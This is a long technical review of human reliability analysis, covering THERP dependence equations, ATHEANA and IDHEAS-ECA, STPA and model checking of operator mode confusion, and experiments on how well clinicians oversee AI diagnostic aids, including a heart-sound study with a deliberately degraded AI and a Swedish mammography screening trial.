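Suppose one operator sets a row of valves, a colleague checks them, and each fails 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. But two people who had the same training and read the same gauge may well make the same mistake, and a checker who trusts a colleague may not check carefully.

The most widely used way of allowing for this comes from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann published as a handbook in 1983. It raises the second person's error probability once the first person has failed. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that its five equations are versions of one formula. If k is the second person's error probability without any influence from the first, and a is the degree of dependence,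 then

P(second fails, given that the first has failed) = a + (1 − a) × k.

The table gives the results when both people have an error probability of 0.01.

| Level of dependence | a | Second fails after the first has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | 1/20 | 0.06 | about 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | 1/7 | 0.15 | about 1 in 660 |
| High | 1/2 | 0.505 | about 1 in 200 |
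| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 |

Under high dependence, replacing the checker with one ten times as reliable hardly helps. The checker's k falls to 0.001, but both people still fail together about 1 time in 200. Giving the checker a separate gauge, or a form to complete before seeing the first operator's work, would do more because it reduces the dependence, a.

The values of a have never had a documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park tried to estimate a from students who started up a simulated reactor. In the eight pairs of actions they report, it ranged from about 20 to 100 per cent, so every pair was above THERP's moderate level. However, each estimate comes from 12 to 16 runs in which only one or two students failed both actions. One of the 100 per cent estimates comes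 from a single student. A student who was bad at the task might also fail twice without the first failure causing the second, and the calculation would count this as dependence. Yang and Park describe the results as preliminary.

Analysts also disagree about what to assume when they have no data. Traditional methods in the US nuclear industry treat the human failures in an accident sequence as dependent unless the analyst can show otherwise. Whaley and colleagues argue instead that large tasks, such as isolating a leak or restoring cooling, are usually independent unless a wrong belief about the plant persists from one to the next. New information can remove the dependence by correcting that belief.

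A method from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, develops this idea. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) explains that the traditional approach can produce tens of thousands of combinations to evaluate. An analyst using the new method instead looks for a plausible cause that would make several actions fail at once. For example, a crew that does not realise the reactor coolant pumps' seals have lost their cooling may take none of the actions that would protect the seals. The analyst adds this shared failure to the fault tree as one event, alongside the separate failure of each action.

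The method also allows for a crew that misjudges the situation and works on the wrong problem. EPRI recommends a probability of 5 in 10,000 for this when the crew has less than an hour to recover, and 5 in 100,000 when it has longer, because extra staff may arrive and notice the mistake. Both figures are cautious allowances based on earlier guidance, not rates observed in crews. Reviewers in April 2026 found no fundamental flaw in the method but wanted better documentation of how analysts identify the shared causes.

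### Wrong actions taken for plausible reasons

An omitted step is fairly easy to include in a fault tree because the procedure defines what should have happened. Actions that operators take deliberately, believing them to be right, are harder to predict. At Three Mile Island, operators deliberately cut back the emergency cooling water because a level gauge suggested that the reactor's coolant system was too full. Hussey and Atchison note that older techniques, including THERP, have difficulty with such decisions.

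The NRC's staff developed ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis) to analyse harmful actions that a competent crew might choose to take. The analyst starts with one such action and looks for circumstances that could lead a crew to choose it, such as a faulty instrument, a procedure that fits the situation badly, or an accident that differs from the version crews have practised. The analyst then estimates how often those circumstances arise and how likely a crew is to take the action when they do. If a misleading valve indicator is present in 2 per cent of emergencies and 40 per cent of crews would act on it, the probability of the harmful action in any given emergency is 0.008.

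This approach suits the leaking relief valve in Roth and colleagues' simulator study, where the indicator showed the valve as closed. An analyst who considered only misreadings would miss the danger, because the crews read the indicator correctly. ATHEANA's weakness is that its probabilities come from expert panels. Experts may be good at thinking of misleading circumstances, but Weston and colleagues' results give little reason to trust experts' estimates of how crews will perform in them.

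The NRC's more recent method, the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, is meant to rely more on data. It divides a task into five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, carrying out the action, and coordination between teams. Failure in any of them can make the whole task fail. A crew fails at understanding if it sees every gauge but explains the readings wrongly, and at decision-making if it explains them correctly but chooses a poor plan. The analyst describes the conditions using 20 factors, and software combines these with human error data to estimate the probability of each kind of failure.

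IDHEAS-ECA also treats running out of time separately from making a mistake. SPAR-H treats shortage of time as one more multiplier, whereas an analyst using IDHEAS-ECA estimates one distribution for the time the crew needs and another for the time it has. Suppose a crew needs 20 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes, and has exactly 30. If the time needed follows a bell curve, the crew will be too slow about 2.3 per cent of the time. With a further 1 per cent chance of a mistake, the total chance of failure is about 3.3 per cent. Better training might reduce either part, but a clearer display would help little if the crew mainly needs more time to walk to a valve.

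Analysts using the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer model of dependence ask how failure in one task changes the conditions for the next, rather than checking only what the two tasks have in common, such as the same crew or location. For example, a crew that has just misdiagnosed a leak may have less time left and may be using the wrong procedure. Each of these changes affects a specific factor in the error estimate for the next task, so the analyst has to explain the dependence instead of choosing a level from a table.

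### Predictions compared with real crews

For many years, analysts had little evidence on whether any of these methods predicted how operators perform. The International HRA Empirical Study was designed to test them. In late 2006, 14 crews of licensed operators took part in simulated emergencies at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. They faced a ruptured steam generator tube and a total loss of feedwater, each in a basic and a more difficult version. Analysts using different methods predicted how crews would do on nine actions in the first emergency and four in the second. According to the NRC, the Halden researchers collected the results and a separate group of experts compared them with the predictions.

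Two of the actions show how much a small change in circumstances can matter. In both, a relief valve stuck slightly open and the crew had five minutes to close a second valve behind it. All seven crews closed the second valve in time when the indicator correctly showed the relief valve as open, but all seven failed when it wrongly showed the relief valve as closed. An average error rate for "fails to isolate a leaking valve" would therefore not describe how crews performed in either case.

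No method predicted well for every action, and the estimated failure rates for the most difficult actions tended to be too low. The final report of the international study therefore compares the methods' strengths and weaknesses without naming a best one. The analysts often gained more from working out what would make an action hard than from the final calculation. Fourteen crews are too few to check a predicted failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so the comparison is most useful for identifying which actions crews find difficult.

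The international study could not separate the effect of a method from that of the people using it. A follow-up study in the United States therefore gave the same method to more than one team. It used a plant's training simulator, three scenarios and five actions, and the analysts had better access to information from the plant. Teams using the same method still reached different estimates, largely because they disagreed about what the crew would be doing and what would make it hard. A safety case that gives only the method and the estimate therefore leaves out the analyst's account of the task, which most needs checking.

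The studies helped persuade the NRC to develop the IDHEAS methods. A better structure should make analysts' reasoning easier to compare, but two teams may still describe the same emergency differently.

### Digital and AI-supported control rooms

Most of the data for IDHEAS-ECA come from conventional reactors and their simulators. Newer control rooms replace rows of fixed gauges with screens and automate more of the work, so operators may fail in ways that are rare in the existing data. *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization* applies IDHEAS-ECA to digital instrumentation and control. Hildebrandt and Arigi chose the same method because it is based on data and describes tasks in a structured way.

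Dividing the task into functions can reveal opposing effects that an overall error rate would hide. A screen that groups related alarms could make a fault easier to detect, while automation that has already compensated for the fault could make it harder to understand. The analyst still needs figures for the new conditions, and an analyst who takes them from an older control room assumes that the change of equipment makes little difference.

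An AI adviser that suggests a diagnosis raises the same problem as a human checker. Suppose the adviser and the operator would each be wrong 1 time in 100. Both would be wrong 1 time in 10,000 if the operator works out the diagnosis independently, but about 1 time in 200 under THERP's high level of dependence, which might apply if the operator usually accepts the advice. The second figure is only an illustration, because Swain and Guttmann did not design the levels for a person and a program. Still, it shows that the adviser's accuracy alone is not enough to estimate its benefit.

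### A tenfold limit on credit for alarms

Many process plants use a simpler approach than any of these methods. Analysts commonly credit an operator's response to an alarm with reducing risk by no more than a factor of 10, which means assuming that it fails at least 1 time in 10. If a fault occurs once in 10 years, a relief valve fails to contain it 1 time in 100 and the alarm response fails 1 time in 10, the accident should happen once in 10,000 years.

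The credit depends on several conditions. The alarm must not share equipment with whatever caused the fault. If a failed pressure sensor both opens the feed valve and is supposed to trigger the alarm, the operator hears no alarm and the accident in this example happens once in 1,000 years. The alarm must also be easy to tell apart from others, and someone must always be there to hear it. That person needs a written response they have practised, and enough time to diagnose the problem, act and let the process recover.

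SPAR-H's figures suggest that the limit is reasonable but not especially cautious. Under normal conditions, diagnosis and action together have an error probability of about 0.011, much lower than the limit assumes. High stress and a highly complex fault raise the probability for diagnosis alone to 0.1, which leaves no allowance for failures of the sensor, the alarm or the valve. The crew with the poor procedure, whose estimated error probability was 0.34 or more, would not qualify for tenfold credit.

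A plant might also claim the limit twice, by installing two alarms for the same danger and counting a tenfold reduction in risk for each, or a hundredfold in total. That total is too high if the same operator answers both alarms, because an operator who has dismissed the first may dismiss the second for the same reason. If the first response fails 1 time in 10, THERP's high level of dependence gives the second a 55 per cent chance of failing too. Both then fail about 1 time in 18, so the two alarms reduce the risk about eighteenfold.

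### What a failure rate leaves out

Each of these calculations needs a definition of failure, and when operators deliberately depart from a procedure, the definition can decide the result. Seven of the crews in Roth and colleagues' study left safety injection off. All seven failed if failure means not following the written step, but only two failed if it means leaving injection off when the reactor needed it. An analyst who uses the first definition counts five sound decisions as errors. To apply the second, the analyst has to know which crews had a leak, which is what the crews were trying to find out.

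Some analysts, including Hussey and Atchison, avoid the difficulty by treating deliberate rule-breaking as a separate subject. Hussey and Atchison suggest that it is seldom a significant cause of accidents in the armed forces because personnel are well trained and disciplined. The later audits of US Air Force flights suggest that discipline does not prevent rule-breaking, though Hussey and Atchison may still be right about accidents. Either way, an error probability that covers only unintended mistakes does not describe everything operators do.

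Improvised rescues are also missing, because Weston and colleagues credit only recovery actions that an analyst has identified beforehand and exclude random actions that fall completely outside the procedures. This is sensible, since nobody can estimate the probability of an action they haven't thought of. But it also leaves out improvised actions that damage the plant, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out, so the risk estimate could be too high or too low.

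One crew studied by Roth and colleagues stopped a tank from bursting by closing a valve that was not in any procedure step. An analyst could now add that action to a fault tree and estimate how often crews would fail to take it, but the estimate would not apply to the next fault that the procedures do not cover.

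## Modelling the operator as a controller or a state machine

Some accidents happen even though every part of a system works as designed, and failure rates are little help in predicting them. The *STPA Handbook* describes a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. It touched down softly in a crosswind, so the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate and the thrust reversers did not deploy. The pilots assumed that the reversers were working and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The engines pushed the aircraft forwards instead, and it hit a highway embankment.

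An analyst can look for such combinations without estimating human error probabilities. In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analyst treats the pilots as controllers who act on what they believe about the aircraft. In formal verification, the analyst describes both pilots and aircraft as state machines, and a computer searches every path through them.

### The control loop

In STPA, a controller is a person, organisation or device that acts on a controlled process to keep it within safe limits. It takes control actions, such as opening a valve, and receives feedback, such as a pressure reading. It has a process model, which represents the controlled process, and a control algorithm for choosing actions. An operator's process model is a mental model, and the operator's "algorithm" is a mixture of procedures, training and experience. The Tupolev pilots' choice made sense given their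 mental model, which was wrong about the reversers.

The analyst draws these loops for the whole system, with air traffic control above the flight crew and the crew above the aircraft's automation. An arrow pointing down to the crew means that air traffic control can instruct them, but it doesn't imply that they will obey. Leveson and Thomas point out that people may have good reason to disregard an instruction when following it would cause a loss.

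The analyst asks when each control action could lead to a hazard. The table adapts the handbook's example of a crew switching off an airliner's brake control unit, which brakes automatically on landing and stops the wheels from skidding.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not taking it | The crew leaves the unit on when the brakes behave abnormally |
| Taking it | The crew switches the unit off when it is working normally and the aircraft needs its anti-skid function |
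| Taking it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The crew switches the unit off before automatic braking has finished |
| Stopping it too soon or continuing too long | Does not apply, because switching off has no duration |

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete. But the analyst still has to think of the circumstances, such as abnormal braking, and may miss some. The circumstances must also be facts about the aircraft, not the crew's beliefs, which enter the analysis later as possible causes.

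The analyst reverses an entry to get a requirement, for example that the crew must switch the unit off when the brakes behave abnormally. The analyst then writes causal scenarios to explain why a crew might not do this. The unit may give no sign of a fault, or the crew may misread the sign. The procedure may not tell them to switch the unit off. They may also have pressed the switch and assumed that it worked, in which case the fault lies between the switch and the unit. Training could help a crew read a fault light correctly, but only if the unit has one.

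STPA considers the worst case and gives no probabilities. Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons, it has found every scenario that fault trees and similar methods found, plus many more, at lower cost. They developed and teach the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. A longer list of scenarios also leaves engineers to decide which ones matter most.

### France's questions about the operator

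The handbook advises analysts to consult human-factors experts about operators' mental models, but many engineering teams have no such experts. *Engineering for humans* (France, 2017), an MIT master's thesis, extends STPA to help engineers understand why an unsafe action may have looked appropriate to the person who took it. The analyst asks how the operator chose the action, what they believed about the system, and how they came to believe it.

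France had already worked on an example with General Motors. In *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist*, Green, Vernacchia and colleagues (2016) considered a driver who does not brake when an automatic parking system fails to react to an obstacle. The driver may think the system is on when it has switched itself off, a mistake about its state. The driver may know it is on but wrongly expect it to brake, a mistake about its behaviour. Or the driver may see the obstacle without realising that the car will hit it, a mistake about the environment.

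The analyst then looks for the cause of the mistake. A driver may not have noticed the system switching itself off, or may have noticed a change on the display without understanding it. A louder chime might help in the first case but probably not in the second.

A driver whose beliefs are all correct may still not brake. They may not know that the brake pedal works while the system is on, may try to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for it to react. A fault tree with a single entry for "driver fails to brake" would not distinguish these cases.

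Green and colleagues compared four designs and counted the unsafe control actions they found for each.

| What the parking system does | Driver's unsafe actions | Computer's unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Steers | 42 | 5 |
| Steers and brakes | 41 | 13 |
| Also changes gear and accelerates | 38 | 28 |
| Also detects and responds to obstacles | 44 | 28 |

Automating more of the job hardly changed the number of ways the driver could contribute to an accident. The counts do not measure how often these actions would occur, so the most automated design could still be the safest.

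France and Thomas (2017), in a paper also called *Engineering for Humans*, applied the extension to how pilots control pitch when recovering an aircraft from a stall, using scenarios from Air France Flight 447. On that flight, ice blocked a probe that measured airspeed, and the autopilot switched itself off. The flight control computers kept working but no longer protected the aircraft against a stall. A pilot who had not registered this change could reasonably have expected the computers to prevent a stall.

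*Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten, 2021) applied France's questions to lorry drivers at a Dutch port. When a terminal closed, signs directed drivers to a holding area, but many drove to the closed terminal anyway. The team identified 92 unsafe control actions and more than 400 scenarios that could explain them, then designed 29 measures to address them all. The team interviewed two representatives of the port's management but no drivers, so the scenarios about drivers' reasons are informed guesses.

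Phillips and colleagues also criticise the model because its questions overlap, since beliefs affect choices, and because it still treats a person much like a machine with sensors and an internal program. People also act to find things out. A driver may go to the terminal to see whether it is really closed, or because earlier signs were wrong. Phillips and colleagues prefer to ask what the person is trying to achieve and what their surroundings allow them to do. They tried this on one unsafe action and got richer explanations, but had not yet tested it in interviews with drivers.

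### Teams and organisations

Newer versions of STPA deal with several controllers at once. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) develops STPA-Teaming, a method for finding unsafe combinations of actions. If a pilot and an uncrewed aircraft share the job of watching for other traffic, each could leave it to the other, both could react to the same aircraft, or one could hand the job over before the other is ready. A responsibility model might show that both have the duty, while analysts use STPA-Teaming to examine what happens when neither or both of them act.

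The number of combinations grows quickly. If two controllers each have five actions that they may or may not take, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations before considering timing. Kopeikin's algorithm starts with broad groups of actions to keep the number manageable. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together, the method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. Some of the improvement may have come from analysing the system again.

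*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) extends France's work to managers and regulators. One example is the US Food and Drug Administration failing to audit a company whose medical devices perform below standard. The agency may have received reports that showed the problem and not acted on them, or the reports may not have shown it. Harrington's templates make the analyst consider both possibilities, which need different remedies.

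### Mode confusion and model checking

A computer cannot run an STPA diagram. An analyst who works through it by hand may overlook an unusual sequence of events, especially when the machine has many modes. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine behaves, such as whether an autopilot holds its altitude or climbs. Mode confusion occurs when the operator is wrong about which mode the machine is in.

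Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, proposed a way to search for mode confusion automatically. The analyst describes both the machine and the operator's mental model of it as finite state machines, which list states and the events that cause moves between them. A program called a model checker then follows every possible sequence of events through both descriptions. If the two can diverge, the program reports a sequence that makes them do so, called a counterexample.

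Rushby suggests taking the mental model from human-factors experts or training materials. It will not match every individual, but a confusion that arises from a correct reading of the training manual is likely to affect many people. The designer can then change the machine, the manual or the procedure.

Sometimes the specification is the problem. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) reports 23 transitions in which the specification did not determine what would happen next, so two manufacturers could follow it correctly and build machines that behave differently. It also reports 52 transitions that broke at least one of the paper's rules for making the system's internal state clear to the driver.

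### A handover that the driver misses

A small example is Green and colleagues' driver, who does not notice that the parking system has switched itself off. Suppose the system steers and brakes while it is on, and comes on only when the driver presses a button. A sensor fault can switch it off at any time, and the only sign is a small lamp going out. The driver brakes for obstacles when they believe the system is off, and otherwise leaves braking to the system.

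The model needs to keep track of whether the system is on, whether the driver believes it is on, and whether the car's path is blocked. That gives eight combinations. Two of them cannot occur, because the system is never on while the driver believes it is off. The other six are:

| State | System | Driver believes it is | Path | Who brakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Clear | Nobody needs to |
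| 2 | On | On | Clear | Nobody needs to |
| 3 | Off | On | Clear | Nobody needs to |
| 4 | Off | Off | Blocked | Driver |
| 5 | On | On | Blocked | System |
| 6 | Off | On | Blocked | Nobody |

The safety requirement is that the driver or the system brakes whenever the path is blocked, so the model checker looks for a way to reach state 6. It finds the path 1 → 2 → 3 → 6, in which the driver switches the system on, the system switches itself off without the driver noticing, and an obstacle appears. It also finds 1 → 2 → 5 → 6, in which the system has already reacted to the obstacle when it switches itself off. Testing the handover only in an empty car park would miss the second path.

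State 3 is mode confusion that has not yet caused harm. A driver could pass through it many times without learning that anything was wrong.

Adding a chime when the system switches itself off makes states 3 and 6 unreachable if the analyst assumes that the driver always hears the chime and understands it at once. The model checker then confirms that the design is safe. But both unsafe paths return if the model allows the driver to miss the chime.

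A better fix is to change the system so that it brings the car to a halt and holds it there until the driver presses the accelerator, instead of switching off. This adds a state 7, in which the car is stationary. Both unsafe paths disappear, because the car stays still even if the driver misses the chime.

The new design still depends on the driver knowing whether the system is on. A driver who thinks the system is just slow might press the accelerator to speed it up. The system would then switch off while the driver believed it was still on, giving the path 1 → 2 → 7 → 3 → 6. The designer could keep automatic braking for obstacles active after the driver takes over, so that safety no longer depends on the driver's belief. Safety would then depend on the obstacle sensor, whose failure may have caused the handover.

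Stopping also has to be safe. It usually is in a car park, but stopping on a motorway could cause a collision, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop.

### Task models and generated errors

The driver in this example follows one simple rule, but most operators' tasks have many steps. Bolton and Bass's *Model Checking Human-automation Interaction with Enhanced Operator Function Model* describes a notation for such tasks, the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM). It divides a task into activities and then into single actions, such as pressing a key. It specifies the order of the actions and the conditions for starting, repeating and finishing an activity. Because every part of the notation has an exact meaning, software can translate the task into a state machine and combine it with models of the machine, its display and its surroundings.

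A task model of this kind initially describes what the operator should do. Checking it can reveal hazards that arise even when the operator makes no mistakes. To look for hazards caused by mistakes, the software also has to generate the mistakes.

In *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human-automation interaction using model checking*, Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012) generated human errors defined by their outward form, such as omitting or repeating an action. They tried the method on a model of a radiation therapy machine. One generated error led to a potential problem, and they found a design change that prevented it.

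This approach can produce a great many paths. If an operator can do each of ten steps correctly, skip it or do it twice, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible sequences. Allowing at most two errors reduces the number to 201, but the analysis then misses any accident that needs three or more errors. Bolton and colleagues therefore measured how the number of states and the checking time grew.

Bolton and Bass, in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, instead generate errors from their likely cause, which is misapplied strategic knowledge. Strategic knowledge is what operators know about when to start, repeat or finish an activity. An operator who misjudges whether "conditions degrade" might carry out every step of a shutdown correctly but begin at the wrong moment. A list of skipped and repeated key presses would not describe this error well.

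Bolton, Houser and Molinaro (2019), in *A formal method for assessing the impact of task-based erroneous human behavior*, applied a later method to the firing procedures of an Apache helicopter. The method found both known and previously unknown failures. Rediscovering the known ones shows that the model can produce problems that occur outside it.

With this approach, the analyst also does not have to decide whether a deliberate departure, such as leaving safety injection off, counts as a failure. A model checker can explore that path and determine whether the reactor stays safe.

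### How to represent judgement

Before a state machine can include a condition like "if conditions degrade", the analyst must decide how the modelled operator will respond to it. The simplest option is to let the operator choose freely within limits. For example, the operator might never cut off the feed below 10 bar, always cut it off above 11 bar, and either cut it off or leave it on in between. The model checker tries both choices at every point in the middle range. If the plant stays safe on every path, operators can interpret "degrade" differently without endangering anyone. If not, the counterexample shows where the vague wording matters.

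The limits on the operator's behaviour determine how useful the result is. In almost any model, an operator who can do anything at any time will eventually cause an accident, for example by driving into the obstacle on purpose. If the limits are too narrow, the proof leaves out things that real operators do.

The modeller can also attach probabilities to transitions. Suppose the original parking system switches itself off in 2 per cent of manoeuvres, the driver fails to notice in 10 per cent of those cases, and an obstacle then appears in 5 per cent of the cases the driver misses. The chance of reaching state 6 by this path is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000 manoeuvres. For larger models, statistical model checking estimates such a probability from many simulated runs. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), a paper on robots that help people to dress, cites its use with models of people and service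 robots. This method again relies on uncertain human error probabilities, but the model at least shows where each one enters the calculation.

The analyst can also state the judgement as an explicit assumption, for example that the pilot will always answer a question from the automation. Such an assumption needs testing. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2025) used AGREE, a tool that checks whether a design's guarantees follow from its assumptions, on a model of a pilot and a partly autonomous system. AGREE found a two-step counterexample in which the sensor in use was unreliable and the pilot neither agreed nor disagreed with the warning about it, so the system kept using that sensor. Assuming that pilots always reply would have ruled out this case before the analysis began.

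In each case, the proof holds only for operators whose behaviour fits the model. A safety case that relies on the proof must therefore state what behaviour the model assumes and give separate evidence that operators behave that way.

### Comparing models with what people do

One check is to record operators at work and compare each recording with the model. If an operator does something the model does not allow, the proof does not cover that operator. A task model copied from the written procedure would have excluded the eight crews in Roth and colleagues' study that left the feedwater valves open, unless it also allowed for skipped steps.

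A single recording can show that a model omits something operators do, but no number of recordings can show that it includes everything they might do. Beliefs are also harder to record than actions. A camera can show that a driver pressed the accelerator, but the researcher may have to stop the exercise and ask whether the driver thought the system was still on.

Simulation can help early in design, before there are any operators to record. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines it with model checking to find automation surprises. A model checker covers every path through a simplified system, while a simulation covers fewer paths but can represent timing and motion more realistically.

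*Plenty to FRET About* cites a framework that adds experiments to this combination, for a factory task in which a person and a robot hand over parts. If the model checker finds the task safe but people in the experiment get into danger, the model is missing something. If a danger appears only in the model, the experiment may have been too short, or the model may allow something people never do.

*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) reports that most earlier formal work used fixed models of the operator or models of what the operator ought to do. The paper's method instead learns a state machine from behaviour produced by ACT-R, a computer simulation of human thinking. It then searches for a strategy that lets the automation keep the system safe whatever the modelled person does. If it finds none, it refines the model of the person or changes what the automation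 can do. The resulting operator model depends less on one analyst's guesses, but it describes the simulated person, so researchers still have to compare ACT-R's behaviour with that of real operators doing the same task.

An analysis of a team can also start from observations. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* applies a version of STPA for coordination to a drone certification programme run by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. Observations from the programme's missions had revealed poor communication, unclear roles and operators whose intentions did not match what the drones were doing. Starting from such problems makes the scenarios more realistic, but the same observations cannot then be used to test the model independently.

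Engineers can also keep checking an assumption after the system enters service. Work on robot-assisted dressing cited in *Plenty to FRET About* uses runtime verification, in which software monitors the task as it happens and adjusts the robot's behaviour. A parking system could similarly hold the car again if the driver presses the accelerator but does not touch the steering wheel within a second or two. This would catch some drivers who think the system is still steering, but not those who happen to rest a hand on the wheel.

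## What people reliably do when they oversee automation

A proof that a parking system is safe may assume that the driver always notices a chime. Human oversight, the assigned task of watching an automated system and correcting or stopping it when needed, depends on many such assumptions, and researchers have tested some of them. In most of their studies, people caught some of the machine's errors, missed many and seldom knew how many they had missed.

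### Why overseeing gets harder as machines improve

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the central one: the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when an intervention matters most.

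Overseeing automation is difficult partly because faults are rare. If a machine gets 1 output in 1,000 wrong and a reviewer checks 50 a day, the reviewer will meet an error about once a month. As signal detection theory predicts, a person who has learned that errors are rare will demand more evidence before reporting one. Attention also fades during long periods of monitoring, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.

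A machine that is usually right also leads to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. This is often sensible. Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 80 per cent of cases, a program is right in 96 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the program is right about six times in seven. Deferring to the program is the better policy until it deteriorates, but the doctor may have no way of knowing when that happens.

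Operators who are out of practice may fail to recognise a bad result, and they may have too little time to work out what is happening when the machine fails. In a control room, for example, they may have to find out which valves the automation has moved and why. If that takes five minutes and they must act within three, even a skilled and willing operator will be too late.

### Forty-eight physicians and a failing AI

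*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians would notice an AI system getting worse. The participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, half of them abnormal, and classified them as normal or abnormal.

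The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but they had edited its recommendations by hand. Nine of the first ten recommendations were correct, then six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In those last ten cases, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

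Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to classify the sound and rate their confidence first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers expected this technique, called cognitive forcing, to help people spot and override bad advice.

Participants' final answers were 81 per cent correct in the first block and 58 per cent correct in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants' final answers agreed with a wrong recommendation 42 per cent of the time in that block. The unaided accuracy of the people who judged first stayed about the same throughout, so the recordings had not become harder.

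In the first block, participants did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians without it.

Cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the advice got 52 per cent right, which is about chance, while those who saw the advice first got 65 per cent. With only 24 people in each group, this is modest evidence that judging first does harm, but it does not suggest that judging first protects against a failing machine.

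Few of the 48 participants noticed the decline. Afterwards, 6 mentioned it without prompting, and 18 did when the researchers asked whether the system had changed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell by about as much. Among those who judged first, confidence fell even in the answers they gave before seeing the recommendation, although their unaided accuracy had not declined.

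This may be because disagreement is ambiguous evidence. The doctor who is right 80 per cent of the time would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten cases, four or five of the next ten, five of the third ten and eight of the last. More disagreement could mean that the AI was getting worse or that the doctor was. Participants who had read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate had some reason to suspect their own judgement. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest something similar. People who judge first can compare their view with the machine's, but they still do not know which is right.

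Every participant completed the blocks in the same order, and the last block combined wrong advice with mismatched pictures, so it is unclear which of the two produced its results. The participants also had no patient to examine. A real malfunction might be subtler than a fall to zero accuracy within 40 cases, and so harder to notice.

### A screening trial in which AI support helped

A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening had a much better outcome. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

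Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent under the standard method. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. The undetected cancers counted here are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference of 12 per cent. The uncertainty ranges from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more with AI support, so the trial shows that AI support was not much worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

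*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same trial, describes the workflow. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the software hid its marks on suspicious areas until the radiologists turned them on at the end of the reading. This arrangement cut the number of readings by 44 per cent and produced only seven more false alarms.

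Radiologists often overruled the AI. It put 7.2 per cent of mammograms in the highest category, but radiologists recalled only 2.1 per cent of women for further tests. The instructions for a smaller "extra high risk" group were to recall everyone except obvious false alarms, and radiologists recalled 39 per cent of that group.

### What could account for the contrast

Schlicker and colleagues broke the AI on purpose to see whether people would notice. The Swedish researchers tested a whole workflow with an AI they had not tampered with, so their results provide little evidence about whether the radiologists would have noticed a malfunction. Several other differences between the studies could also have mattered.

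| | Heart-sound experiment | Swedish screening trial |
|---|---|---|
| AI's reliability | Fell from 90 per cent to zero | Not deliberately changed |
| What the AI supplied | A verdict, "normal" or "abnormal" | A risk score and marks on suspicious areas |
| Cases with the condition | Half | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| Human second opinion | None | A second reader for the highest-risk cases, and consensus meetings for difficult ones |
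| Readers' experience | 18 of 48 were students | 14 of 16 had read screening mammograms for over five years |
| Standard of comparison | The AI alone, and physicians alone | Two radiologists without AI |

*Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent for inexperienced readers and from 82 per cent to 46 per cent for very experienced readers.

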